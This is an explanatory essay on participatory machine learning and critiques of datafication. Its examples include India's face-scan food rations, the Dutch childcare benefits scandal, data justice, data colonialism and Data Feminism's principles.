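# Participatory Machine Learning with Marginalised Communities and the Critique of Datafication

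## Datafication, action research and machine learning: the basic ideas

Participatory machine learning means building data systems with the people they affect. The researchers and activists who do it mostly work with marginalised communities, which are groups that have less power over the institutions that affect them because of race, gender, class, disability, colonial history or something similar. Critics of datafication argue that companies and states now record a good deal about people that nobody should record, however well the software works. Some of these critics also do participatory machine learning.

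A food programme in India is an example of the systems at issue. The Integrated Child Development Services give food to pregnant women, nursing mothers and small children through about 1.4 million local centres, called anganwadis. Since July 2025, people collecting a take-home ration have had to pass a face scan. The woman must first enter a one-time password sent to the phone number on her record in Aadhaar, the national identity system. A worker then scans her face with a phone app, the Poshan Tracker, which compares it with her Aadhaar photograph. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand, whom it calls Renu to protect her identity. Her Aadhaar photograph was taken when she was 18, and her husband has the linked phone with him on a building site in Delhi. Ten weeks after giving birth, she was no longer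 on the rolls. Her four-year-old son's pre-school place was also in doubt because his record depends on hers.

The Ministry of Women and Child Development told parliament in *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) that the scan exists "to ensure that benefit is given only to the intended beneficiary". The safeguards it listed were encryption, role-based access, and automatic deletion of temporary data when the worker logs out. These protect the photograph from theft but would not have helped Renu.

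It is hard to say how many women share her problem. Ministry figures for December 2025 show that 27.9 million out of 47.3 million people had received rations through face recognition, and Rizwan concludes that nearly half were "locked out". The figures don't establish that, since Rizwan also found that many centres in Jharkhand had had no food to give for two months, so some people went without for reasons unrelated to the scan. The ministry gave the percentage as 52.68, which the Deccan Herald also printed, but 27.9 million is 59 per cent of 47.3 million. By June 2026 the reported figures had improved, with the ministry stating that 97.87 per cent of active beneficiaries had passed the identity check and face match, leaving 932,322 people unmatched. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that the ministry gave no number when asked in parliament how many people had gone without food.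 The match rate also covers only *active* beneficiaries, so it leaves out anyone whose name a worker has deleted. Several workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to delete people who kept failing the scan. If this was common, it accounts for some of the improvement.

The women and the workers had no part in designing any of this. Unions warned beforehand that the scan would fail women whose faces change with pregnancy, illness or age, but the ministry went ahead. Nearly 10,000 workers protested in Karnataka in December 2025, and in February 2026 an update let pregnant and nursing women register with other identity documents if a supervisor approved. The ministry has since described a way for a woman to nominate someone else to collect her food. The designers had missed what people in any anganwadi know, that pregnancy alters a face and that the husband takes the family phone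 with him when he goes out.

### Datafication

What happened to Renu's face is an example of datafication, which means turning parts of life into recorded data that somebody can analyse, sell or use to make decisions. Cukier, data editor of *The Economist*, and Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, proposed the word in *The Rise of Big Data* (2013), saying that no good term existed yet. They were mostly enthusiastic about datafication. They distinguished it from digitisation, which converts a book or a film into ones and zeros. A scanned page is digitised, but it is only a picture until software can pick out the words. Their book of the same year, quoted in Mejias and Couldry's *Datafication* (2019), defines datafying something as expressing it in numbers so that someone can arrange it in tables and analyse it.

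Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger give the example of a car seat that Shigeomi Koshimizu, an engineering professor in Tokyo, fitted with sensors measuring pressure at 360 points, each on a scale from zero to 256. In a trial, the readings distinguished between a handful of people with 98 per cent accuracy, so a car might detect a stranger in the seat and require a password. Hardly anyone had thought of sitting as information before. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger then suggested other uses for the same readings, such as detecting when a driver slumps from fatigue. Finding new uses for existing data is a large part of what excited them. Statisticians working with small samples had to decide at the outset what to collect and why, whereas someone who records everything can decide on the purpose later. This also makes consent difficult, because people can't agree in advance to a use that hasn't been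 thought of yet.

The two authors did see dangers. They recalled that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, measured progress in the Vietnam War by counting enemy dead, though the counts were often wrong and were poor evidence of how the war was going. They also cited the anthropologist James Scott on governments that used harvest tables to reorganise farming without knowing how anyone farmed.

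Within a year, Van Dijck (2014) offered a harsher reading in *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, arguing that datafication rests on doubtful claims about what data are and what anyone can know from them. Van Dijck calls the accompanying faith dataism, a secular belief that leads masses of people to trust companies with their personal information and then to extend the same trust to universities and the police. The meaning of datafication has since widened. For Mejias and Couldry, it covers rearranging life so that it keeps yielding data, as when people move their chatting or taxi-hailing into an app. It always involves both turning life into numbers and getting value from them. That value may be profit or state control, though they allow that it can also be civic empowerment. They add that data as such are not the problem, and mention community projects that collect data by consent.

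Recording people is far older than the word "datafication". In *Data(fication)*, Koenen, Schwarzenegger and Kittler (2021) trace the practice from Mesopotamian loan and sale records, through the parish registers that the Catholic Church required after the Council of Trent, to Charles Booth's 16-year survey of the people of London in the late nineteenth century. They also include the Nazi state's use of Hollerith data-processing systems to plan and carry out the Holocaust. They argue that people have always gathered data for a purpose, and that those who gathered it usually held power over those they recorded. They acknowledge, however, that older records were mostly tied to the task they were made for, and that people only later began to amass data first and look for a use afterwards.

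### Action research and participatory design

Two alternative traditions existed long before machine learning became common. One is participatory action research, in which people affected by a problem do research together with trained researchers. The affected people help set the question and use the results to act on the problem. Medrado and Verdegem, in *Participatory action research in critical data studies*, write that it grew out of movements for land reform and against colonial rule at about the same time in Tanzania, India, Brazil, Chile and Colombia.

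Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught poor adults to read, supplied much of the theory. He objected to what he called the banking model, in which teachers deposit knowledge in ignorant pupils, and saw the same relation between researchers and the people they study. His alternative was *conscientização*, usually translated as consciousness-raising, in which people discuss their own situation until they see that it has causes and that they might do something about them. The Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda brought this into social research. During the 1970s he worked with peasants who were occupying large estates on Colombia's Caribbean coast, and shared the results with them partly through illustrated histories of their own struggle, which people with little schooling could use. He rejected the idea that researchers think while their subjects merely live. He adopted the word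 *sentipensante*, "thinking-feeling", for the knowledge he sought, some of which, on this view, people can gain only through experience.

Medrado and Verdegem stress that this tradition sides with the oppressed rather than trying to gather every voice and weigh them all equally. People have since applied the label more broadly, including to work much less radical than occupying an estate. Medrado and Verdegem's own project consisted of four workshops in London in 2022 with 20 participants, 16 of them students. At a conference, a listener asked whether methods made for oppressed groups still work with people who have known little oppression. Medrado and Verdegem think they do, as a way of learning to see how AI affects others.

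Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or whom it will affect. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, trace it to action research and to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where trade unions wanted a say in how employers brought computers into the workplace. In the best-known early case, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with Norway's Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members studied the planning and control systems that managers intended for their plants. At first, as was conventional, the researchers wrote reports for the union. Nygaard and his colleagues then redefined a result as something the union did, locally or nationally, because of the project. This period produced agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems, and shop stewards who specialised in data. Similar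 projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. In the early 1980s, typographers and researchers used mock-ups of future newspaper technology, some made of cardboard, so that printers could show what was wrong with a design before it was built.

Both traditions differ from surveys and consultations in who decides what question to ask. A survey researcher writes the questions, collects the answers and decides what they mean. An institution that holds a consultation has already drafted a plan and can ignore the comments. The Indian ministry might have surveyed mothers on how satisfied they were with the scan, or held a consultation on the timetable. If mothers and anganwadi workers had taken part in the Norwegian sense, they would have worked on the earlier problem of whether food was going astray, where, and what might stop it. They could have concluded that a face scan was the wrong tool. The two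 traditions also differ a little from each other, because participatory design usually starts from a system somebody intends to build, while action research starts from a problem and may never produce a system.

### How a classifier works

Participatory machine learning applies these habits to software that derives its rules from examples, called training data. Often a person has to label the examples by hand first, which is called annotation.

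In a hypothetical example, a tenants' group wants to find news reports of illegal evictions in its city, but there are too many articles for anyone to read them all. Volunteers read a few hundred old articles and mark each one as relevant or not. A program then adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's output matches the volunteers' marks as closely as possible. The result is a classifier, a model that assigns an item to a category, usually by giving it a score. This one gives each new article a score between 0 and 1. The software flags any article that scores above a threshold chosen by the group, and a volunteer reads the flagged articles.

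Now 1,000 new articles arrive, of which 10 are relevant. The classifier flags 30, and 9 of those are right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not relevant | 21 | 969 | 990 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant articles that the classifier finds, here 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are relevant, here 9 out of 30, or 30 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all articles that the classifier sorts correctly, here 9 + 969 = 978 out of 1,000, or 97.8 per cent. When relevant articles are rare, accuracy mostly reflects their rarity. A classifier that flagged nothing would find no evictions but still score 99 per cent, because it would sort all 990 irrelevant articles correctly.

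Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the group raises it, the software might flag only 8 articles, 6 of them relevant. Precision then climbs to 75 per cent and recall drops to 60. Accuracy rises to 99.4 per cent, the best yet, although the group misses three more evictions. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Reading 21 useless articles takes a volunteer an hour or so, whereas a missed report may never be found again, so the lower threshold is probably right for this group. Someone who pays readers by the hour might prefer the higher one. Face matching generally involves the same kind of choice, because the software scores how alike two pictures are and somebody decides what score counts as a match. A stricter setting saves public money by letting fewer impostors through, but it also turns away more women like Renu.

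Other choices come earlier and are harder to see in the numbers. Before they label anything, the volunteers must decide whether it counts as an eviction if the landlord cuts off the electricity and the family leaves on its own. The model will reproduce whatever they decide. Measuring recall also takes labour, since somebody has to read all 1,000 articles to learn that 10 were relevant. The 90 per cent refers to articles, not evictions. If newspapers ignore evictions in the poorest district, the classifier can label every article correctly and the group will still learn nothing about them.

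Affected people could take part in any of this work. Cooper and Zafiroglu point to projects that involved them at every stage, from framing the problem to evaluating the model. They also interviewed 18 people who act as go-betweens in such projects, and heard repeatedly that it is difficult to fit participants' contributions into the formats that machine learning requires. For example, a tenant may know a great deal about how landlords get rid of people, but the model can take this in only as a column of ones and zeros.

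### Ideas from feminist theory

Much of the writing on participation and data uses four terms from feminist theory. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced one of them, intersectionality, in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). It refers to how forms of discrimination combine, so that a person subject to two of them can suffer a harm that neither explains alone. Crenshaw discussed a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs by seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so Black women had the least seniority and lost their jobs. The court observed that General Motors had been hiring women for years, although those women were white, and would not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in a single claim. A table with one column for women and another for Black employees would have hidden Black women in much the same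 way.

In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used the term "matrix of domination" for the way race, class, gender and other systems of power work together. The concept is more about how a society organises power than about any one person's identity. In Collins's view, most people have some advantages and some disadvantages within the matrix.

The term "situated knowledge" comes from Donna Haraway, a historian of science. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), she argued that all knowledge comes from a particular body, place, instrument or position in society. She called the claim to see from no position at all "the god trick". Objectivity, in her sense, requires people to say where they are looking from and to answer for what they see. She did not conclude that all accounts are equally good.

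Standpoint theory holds that people in a subordinate position can come to know things about a social system that those above them tend to miss. A servant, for example, has to understand the master's household, while the master can get by without understanding the servant's. Sandra Harding, a philosopher who did much to develop the theory, proposed in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that research should begin from the lives of marginalised people, and that this would make it more objective. Standpoint theorists usually describe a standpoint as something people achieve, typically together and through political struggle, rather than something that comes automatically with oppression. Freire meant something close to this by consciousness-raising.

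### What people disagree about

People who agree that the ration system failed Renu may still want different things. Critics of datafication argue that recording life on this scale mainly serves the companies and states that do it, and that better software would not change that. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, in *Data Feminism* (2020), argue that data can also be used to challenge unequal power, provided those who collect them begin by asking who benefits and who is harmed. Sasha Costanza-Chock, in *Design Justice* (2020), wants the people a design affects to lead the work, and considers merely asking for their opinions far too little. Advocates of data sovereignty, many of them Indigenous, argue above all that a people or community should govern the data about it, including whether anyone may train a model on them. Defenders of refusal think that refusing to build a system, or to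 be counted by one, is sometimes the right political choice. Others would rather rely on trained experts and elected governments, who can consult widely and whom voters can remove, than on whichever group happens to take part.

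## The case against datafication

The ministry could respond to Renu's trouble by collecting newer photographs, loosening the app's matching threshold, and testing the app on women who have just given birth. Critics of datafication expect repairs like these to help some women without changing how the ministry relies on records. They object to what happens when an institution deals with people through records, and they think it happens even when the system is accurate.

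An institution records what it wants to know. The Indian ministry wants to know whether impostors are taking food, so its app records faces and match results, but not whether anyone at home is hungry. Roberts and Zheng, in *Datafication, Dehumanisation and Participatory Development*, describe data as something people make by subtracting from reality, and much of what is lost is local people's understanding of each other. Officials keep records largely so that they can act without interviewing 47 million people, but as a result, a worker who has known a mother for years still needs a face match before handing over the ration.

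If the record is wrong, the mother has to get it changed, often without knowing what it contains, which rule led to the decision against her, or who could overrule it. The more she needs the institution, the more this harms her. A woman who lives on the ration has to accept whatever the ministry decides to record, because she can't avoid the scan by buying her own rice.

These problems are not inherent in records. An institution could record what people ask it to record, let staff overrule the file and hear appeals within a week. Critics claim that institutions with power over poor people seldom do these things, and that datafication makes it easier for them not to. Whether the critics are right depends on how institutions behave in practice, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is one of the best documented cases.

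### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the benefit covered up to 96 per cent of costs for low-income households and 33.3 per cent for high-income ones. The tax authorities paid in advance and calculated the final amount afterwards, so a family could end up owing money without having done anything wrong.

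In 2013 the authorities introduced a risk classification model, which its developers built by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The model checked each new application for several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, and added up the points. An application scored higher the more it resembled those that staff had classed as inaccurate. The software approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the score. Payments to a family stopped as soon as the model selected its application.

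One of the model's factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher risk scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, surely rightly, because a field that raises foreigners' risk scores is a risk factor. The model could also adjust itself as new cases came in. If staff had checked foreigners more closely in the past, they would have found more of their mistakes, and the model would have learned to flag more foreigners for review.

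Machine learning had little to do with what happened next. A hypothetical low-income family with childcare costs of €15,000 a year would receive €14,400 and pay the remaining €600 itself. If it paid late, paid only €500 or forgot to sign the contract with the nursery, the authorities could reclaim the entire €14,400. A rich family with the same costs and the same missing signature would owe about €5,000. Parents whom staff had labelled fraudsters also got the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without any check, if they had received more than €10,000 in a year. Parents with that second label could not repay in instalments. The authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was true. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

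Staff also selected people for investigation by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

Four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could push people into serious debt, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. The scandal became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The cabinet admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

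Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. If the developers had removed the citizenship field, the model might have flagged Dutch and foreign parents more evenly, but a flagged family would still have lost its payments at once and could still have had to repay everything over a signature. This supports the critics, because a fairer model would have distributed the harm more evenly without reducing it much. However, politicians and officials made the repayment rules, courts upheld them for years, and a clerk could have applied them without a computer. The scandal is therefore better evidence against punitive welfare administration than against recording people as such. Computers did increase the scale, since one query could put 6,047 people under suspicion, and they produced a score that the staff acting on it could not explain.

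### Compensation and the parents' own accounts

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The model had not necessarily selected all of them, since manual searches or the rules themselves could also harm parents. Each victim gets a quarter of the amount wrongly withheld or reclaimed, plus €500 for every half-year the problem lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. The average is about €40,400. The state had paid over €1.7 billion in total by then, and about 60 per cent of victims received the minimum, according to official answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

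The ministry assessed parents first with a quick check and then with a fuller assessment, in which a case worker looked further into the systems and asked for the parent's own account. About 14,740 parents who had failed the quick check were recognised as victims in the fuller assessment, roughly a third of all recognised victims. The figure shows how often the two assessments gave different results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of listening to parents, because the ministry attributes the difference to more time and information as well as more room for the parent's story.

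Some officials think the state has recognised too many people. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources close to the assessments said that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. In reply, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, called NRC's reporting incorrect and incomplete. Palmen argued that the mailing records prove only that the tax office sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent responded, so the parent's account always takes precedence. Her argument is very close to what critics of datafication say about records, although the government also had a practical motive, to avoid reopening tens of thousands of cases.

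Parents can claim separately for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000. They can enter their losses on a government website or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out an amount from it. Parents who use the website can get an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three times as long, yet Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five victims choose SGH. They may want somebody to hear them, or they may not trust a government website. SGH was completing about 300 claims a month in September and needed to complete at least 675 for the government to finish by the end of 2027. By October the government was expected to miss that date, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)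 puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million. The budget for the whole operation, which includes debt relief and help for children, is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

The cost to the state may rise further. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a judgment, published on 25 November 2026, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children.

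### Welfare and social structure

Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, described a similar pattern in *Automating Inequality* (2018). In 2006 the state of Indiana hired IBM and other companies to automate decisions about who qualified for welfare. Call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers who knew their clients, and a mistake on a form could count as a failure to cooperate. Over three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. The recession probably brought in more applicants, so automation may not explain the whole increase. But Eubanks also describes individual cases, such as that of Omega Young, who missed an appointment about her health cover because she was in hospital with cancer. The state cut off her benefits, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

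Indiana's system did not need a biased model to do this. Eubanks calls such systems a digital poorhouse, after the institutions where American counties once confined people who asked for relief. She argues that the United States has long sorted the poor into deserving and undeserving, and that automation hides the sorting from everyone else. She applies this argument even to a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child neglect. The county owned the tool, published how it worked and commissioned an ethical review, which is most of what reformers usually ask for. Eubanks objected that the data came largely from public services, so a family that paid privately for drug treatment or therapy left no record there, while a poor family's request for help became grounds for suspicion.

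Lina Dencik and colleagues at Cardiff University ask why a society builds such systems in the first place. After Edward Snowden's revelations about state surveillance, Dencik, Hintz and Cable interviewed British activists for *Towards Data Justice?* (2016) and found that many saw surveillance as a matter for digital-rights specialists. They proposed the term "data justice" to connect surveillance with the inequality and discrimination those activists already campaigned about. In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), Leslie, Katell and colleagues describe this as a break with a debate mostly about privacy, individual rights, security and technical fixes. In Dencik's view, someone who tests the Dutch model for fairness has already accepted the decades of tightening welfare enforcement that produced it.

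Linnet Taylor, who works at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, offers something closer to a set of requirements. In *What Is Data Justice?* (2017), Taylor defines data justice as fairness in how people become visible, and how others represent and treat them, because of the data they produce. Taylor builds it on three pillars:

- Visibility covers both access to representation in data and protection of privacy.
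- Engagement with technology covers a share in the benefits of data and the freedom to decline a technology.
- Non-discrimination covers the power to challenge bias as well as protection from it.

The Dutch system fails on all three of Taylor's pillars. Parents were visible to the tax office but could not see what data it held on them, they could not claim the benefit without being scored, and the model penalised foreigners. Taylor's pillars and Dencik's account mostly address different questions. An official could use the pillars to demand changes soon. Dencik's account offers the official fewer practical steps, but it better explains why a tax office might make all those changes and remain just as harsh.

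These arguments now reach well beyond one scandal. Amnesty examined Denmark's welfare algorithms in 2024, including one that looks for people who have moved abroad and relies partly on nationality. It found that 90 per cent of the cases this algorithm opened were not fraud, a precision of 10 per cent (Fortune, 2024). How much harm the algorithm does depends on whether an opened case means a phone call or a stopped payment. In the Netherlands, Amsterdam gave up a welfare model that it had tried hard to make fair. In May 2026, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*, a commission warned of discrimination in data-driven fraud profiling. Its reason was narrower than Dencik's would be, but it urged a halt to the practice rather than another repair.

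### Is it colonialism?

Leslie and colleagues also report complaints that early data justice research was too Western, focused too much on the economics of data, and neglected older systems of racial and colonial rule. Nick Couldry, a British sociologist of media, and Ulises Mejias, a Mexican-born communication scholar, put colonial rule at the centre. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019) they argue that European empires took land and the labour of the people on it, and that companies now take human life itself, in the form of data. They see data colonialism as literally a new stage of colonialism, which affects people in rich countries as well as former colonies and prepares the way for a new kind of capitalism. They compare terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read aloud to people who knew no Spanish.

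*Dialogues in Data Power* (Jarke and Bates, 2024) includes a chapter of objections. Irene Fubara-Manuel, who studies border technology, thinks the theory turns colonisation into a metaphor and loses sight of its violence. Fubara-Manuel's example is a handprint that the British official William Herschel took from Rajyadhar Kōnāi, a road contractor in Bengal, in place of a signature. Herschel later sent the print to Francis Galton, who used such material to develop the science of fingerprinting. Today citizens of former British colonies must supply more data than others to cross the British border. Fubara-Manuel sees this as a second extraction from people an empire had already catalogued, and as different from a company's use of somebody's holiday photographs.

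Clément Le Ludec, a sociologist of labour, makes a related objection based on fieldwork in Madagascar, where workers prepare data for French AI companies. He doubts that one word can cover both these workers and someone in Paris who posts on Instagram. He and his colleagues interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten firms and surveyed 296 data workers, who usually earned between €96 and €126 a month. Of 48 digital-service companies in the country's tax-free zones, French entrepreneurs owned 26 and Malagasy citizens owned nine. Le Ludec prefers "data extractivism" or "digital coloniality", which he thinks describe the institutions and wages better. Benedetta Brevini, who studies the political economy of communication, is less troubled by the word than by how little the theory covers the mining, electricity, water and waste that data systems involve.

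Couldry and Mejias answer the objection about violence by arguing that colonialism's methods varied enormously between places and centuries, while its function stayed the same, which was to seize resources and find reasons why the seizure was natural. They accept that the effects today are unequal and that people in former colonies often suffer most. The reply is coherent, but if colonialism does not require conquest, foreign rule or racial hierarchy, a great deal of ordinary profiteering begins to look colonial, and the theory becomes hard to disprove. It also explains the Dutch case poorly, because the tax office was trying to get its money back, not turn family life into a product. Eubanks and Dencik are better guides to that kind of case.

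The theory fits companies that train very large AI models more closely. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares these companies to empires because they claim writing and pictures that other people made, depend on cheap labour in countries such as Kenya to label and filter data, and use large amounts of land, water and power. Her account partly answers the objections of Le Ludec and Brevini because it gives data workers and physical resources a large place. Someone could accept nearly all of her evidence and still call the process exploitation rather than colonialism.

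### Records that protect people

Roberts and Zheng apply the argument to international aid. They use the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between knowledge for prediction and control, knowledge that helps people understand one another, and knowledge that helps them get free of domination. In their view, datafied aid mostly serves prediction and control. They cite a review of 49 humanitarian projects that used machine learning to forecast events such as drought and refugee movements. None gave the affected people a decision-making role across the project. Similar problems can arise even in community mapping. A study of mapping projects in Kenya, Indonesia and India found that the communities benefited, but that outside organisations and better-off neighbours benefited more, and that there was no data about the very poorest.

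That last finding also supports collecting data, because it counts being missing from the data as a harm. Poor people often need records more than rich people do. The historian Simon Szreter, in *The Right of Registration* (2007), argued that England's parish registers, which began in 1538, helped poor people prove who they were and where they belonged, and so claim relief under the Poor Laws. Censuses show governments where to put clinics, and death records can reveal that a disease is killing one group faster than another. Renu's trouble included dropping off the rolls. Roberts and Zheng themselves acknowledge that Aadhaar has given many millions of Indians easier access to services, and that datafication can reduce corruption. Audits for discrimination also require data. Amnesty wants governments to stop using nationality to score people for fraud, but an auditor has to know who is foreign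 to check whether a model treats foreigners worse. This problem is close to what D'Ignazio and Klein call the paradox of exposure.

Most of the theorists hold a more moderate position than "the harm lies in datafication itself" would suggest. Taylor's idea of visibility includes a claim to be represented. Mejias and Couldry exempt data that communities collect by consent from their critique, and advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty likewise distinguish between records a people controls and records that others keep about it. Roberts and Zheng suggest that a government building an identity system should run a public dialogue alongside it, so that citizens' concerns can change what the system does. They also cite research on Indian ration shops, where Aadhaar, a system built to remove human discretion, often fails on worn fingerprints and relies on shopkeepers to bend the rules so that people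 can eat.

Eubanks proposes two questions for any such tool: whether it increases the self-determination of the poor, and whether people would tolerate it if it were aimed at anyone else. A parish register that a pauper could use to claim relief does fairly well on both, since it also recorded the squire. Indiana's system fails both. The Dutch model is harder to judge on the second question, because it also scored well-off parents' applications for childcare benefit. Those parents had less to lose, since the benefit covered about a third of their costs, compared with nearly all of poorer parents' costs.

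## D'Ignazio and Klein: using data to challenge power

Christine Darden joined NASA's Langley Research Center in 1967 with a master's degree in applied mathematics. Men with similar degrees became engineers there, while women went into computing pools and did the engineers' calculations. Darden asked her division chief why, and two weeks later she had a post researching sonic booms. Men still rose faster than she did. Gloria Champine, who worked in Langley's Equal Opportunity Office, made a bar chart from figures she had been collecting on gender and rank. The chart shocked the director of Darden's division, and Darden got the promotion she was due.

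D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) begin *Data Feminism* with this story partly because it is less cheerful than it looks. Champine's figures helped Darden, a Black woman, get fairer treatment from a powerful employer, but Darden probably needed them because her managers would not have taken her word. D'Ignazio teaches urban planning at MIT, and Klein is a literary scholar at Emory University who also works with data. They accept most of what Eubanks says about automated welfare, but they are more hopeful than the harsher critics of datafication because they think people with little power can use data against those who have more.

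D'Ignazio and Klein define data feminism as a way of thinking about data that draws on direct experience, a commitment to action and intersectional feminist thought. It concerns power in general, so it also applies to projects that have nothing to do with women. Its aim is what they call co-liberation, which rests on the idea that unequal power harms everyone, including those who benefit from it, so both sides have a reason to end it. They also prefer to talk about justice and oppression rather than ethics and bias. In the Dutch case, a search for bias might stop at the model's citizenship field, but somebody who starts from oppression would also examine the repayment rules.

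### Seven principles, and two more

The book has a chapter on each of seven principles:

1. Examine power. Ask who does the work with data, who benefits, and whose goals come first. The American retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases of about 25 products. Yet in 2018 the United States still had no national system for tracking complications in childbirth, although Black women were over three times as likely as white women to die from causes related to pregnancy or birth.
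2. Challenge power. Use data to act against unequal power, whether by collecting them, analysing them, imagining alternatives or teaching. Gwendolyn Warren, an organiser in Detroit, insisted that the academic geographers she worked with give something back, and they taught local people mapping in free courses that counted towards a degree.
3. Elevate emotion and embodiment. Treat what people know from living in a body as knowledge, and let a chart move its readers. The design firm Periscopic drew an arc for each of 11,419 people who died in shootings in the United States in 2013. Each arc changes colour at the age when the person died and carries on to the age the person might have reached. The lost years add up to 502,025, or about 44 for each person.
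4. Rethink binaries and hierarchies. Question the categories in a dataset before counting anything. D'Ignazio plotted national figures on American computer science degrees for the book, but the source sorted every graduate as a man or a woman, so the graph shows nothing about nonbinary people.
5. Embrace pluralism. Combine many perspectives, with priority for local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge.
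6. Consider context. Find out how the data came about. In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight announced that Nigeria had had more than 3,608 kidnappings of young women in the previous year, and then had to retract the story. It had relied on GDELT, a database compiled from news reports, which could log many reports of one kidnapping as many kidnappings.
7. Make labour visible. Credit and value everyone whose work went into the data. Google gave the people who scanned books for its Google Books database identity cards that kept them out of most of its campus.

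In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) restated these principles for AI and tentatively suggested two more. The first concerns the environment. AI needs a lot of electricity and water, and they argued that its benefits go mainly to well-off users in rich countries while people in poorer countries suffer more from climate change. They considered this a feminist issue because the damage also affects men and women unequally.

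The other concerns consent. People use AI to make pornographic images of women without their agreement, and companies train models on family photographs, artwork and personal blogs without asking. Klein and D'Ignazio mention a definition from Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, under which consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Reversibility alone would be a demanding standard, since removing a photograph's influence from a trained model is far harder than deleting the file. Klein and D'Ignazio note that other feminists find such definitions too individual, and they would like collective consent as well. They don't specify how a group would give or withdraw it.

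### Missing data and counterdata

In 2016 the artist Mimi Onuoha made *The Library of Missing Datasets*, a filing cabinet of labelled but empty folders. One label reads "People excluded from public housing because of criminal records". Missing data, in this sense, are data that the responsible institutions do not collect about a serious problem. The term is an accusation, because it implies that someone should have collected the data.

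Institutions sometimes don't count things because there is no profit in it, which is how D'Ignazio and Klein explain the childbirth example. A shop can make money by knowing who is pregnant, but not by knowing who died. Other institutions would look bad if they counted properly. American law requires colleges to publish the number of sexual assaults on campus, but the colleges report on themselves, and a high number may put off applicants and their parents. Three of D'Ignazio's journalism students noticed that Williams College, a small rural college, seemed to have an epidemic of assault, while Boston University, a large urban one, had strikingly few cases. They compared the official figures with anonymous student surveys, consulted experts and interviewed survivors, and concluded that the truth was closer to the reverse. Many of the colleges with high figures were putting more resources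 into support for survivors. Even a dataset with no missing entries can therefore fail to show where assault is more common.

Counterdata are data that people outside an institution collect to fill gaps in its records or challenge them. In 1971 the Detroit Geographic Expedition and Institute, in which Warren led young Black residents working with white academic geographers, published a map of places where commuters had run over Black children. At one street corner, white drivers had killed six children in six months. The records of the deaths were not public, so Warren cultivated people with political connections who could get the times, places and drivers' names from the police. D'Ignazio and Klein compare this map with one from 1939, on which the local board of commerce and a federal agency coloured Detroit neighbourhoods red, including all the Black ones, to mark them as bad risks for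 home loans. The 1971 map uses much the same techniques, but it was made by people who lived in those neighbourhoods rather than by people with power over them.

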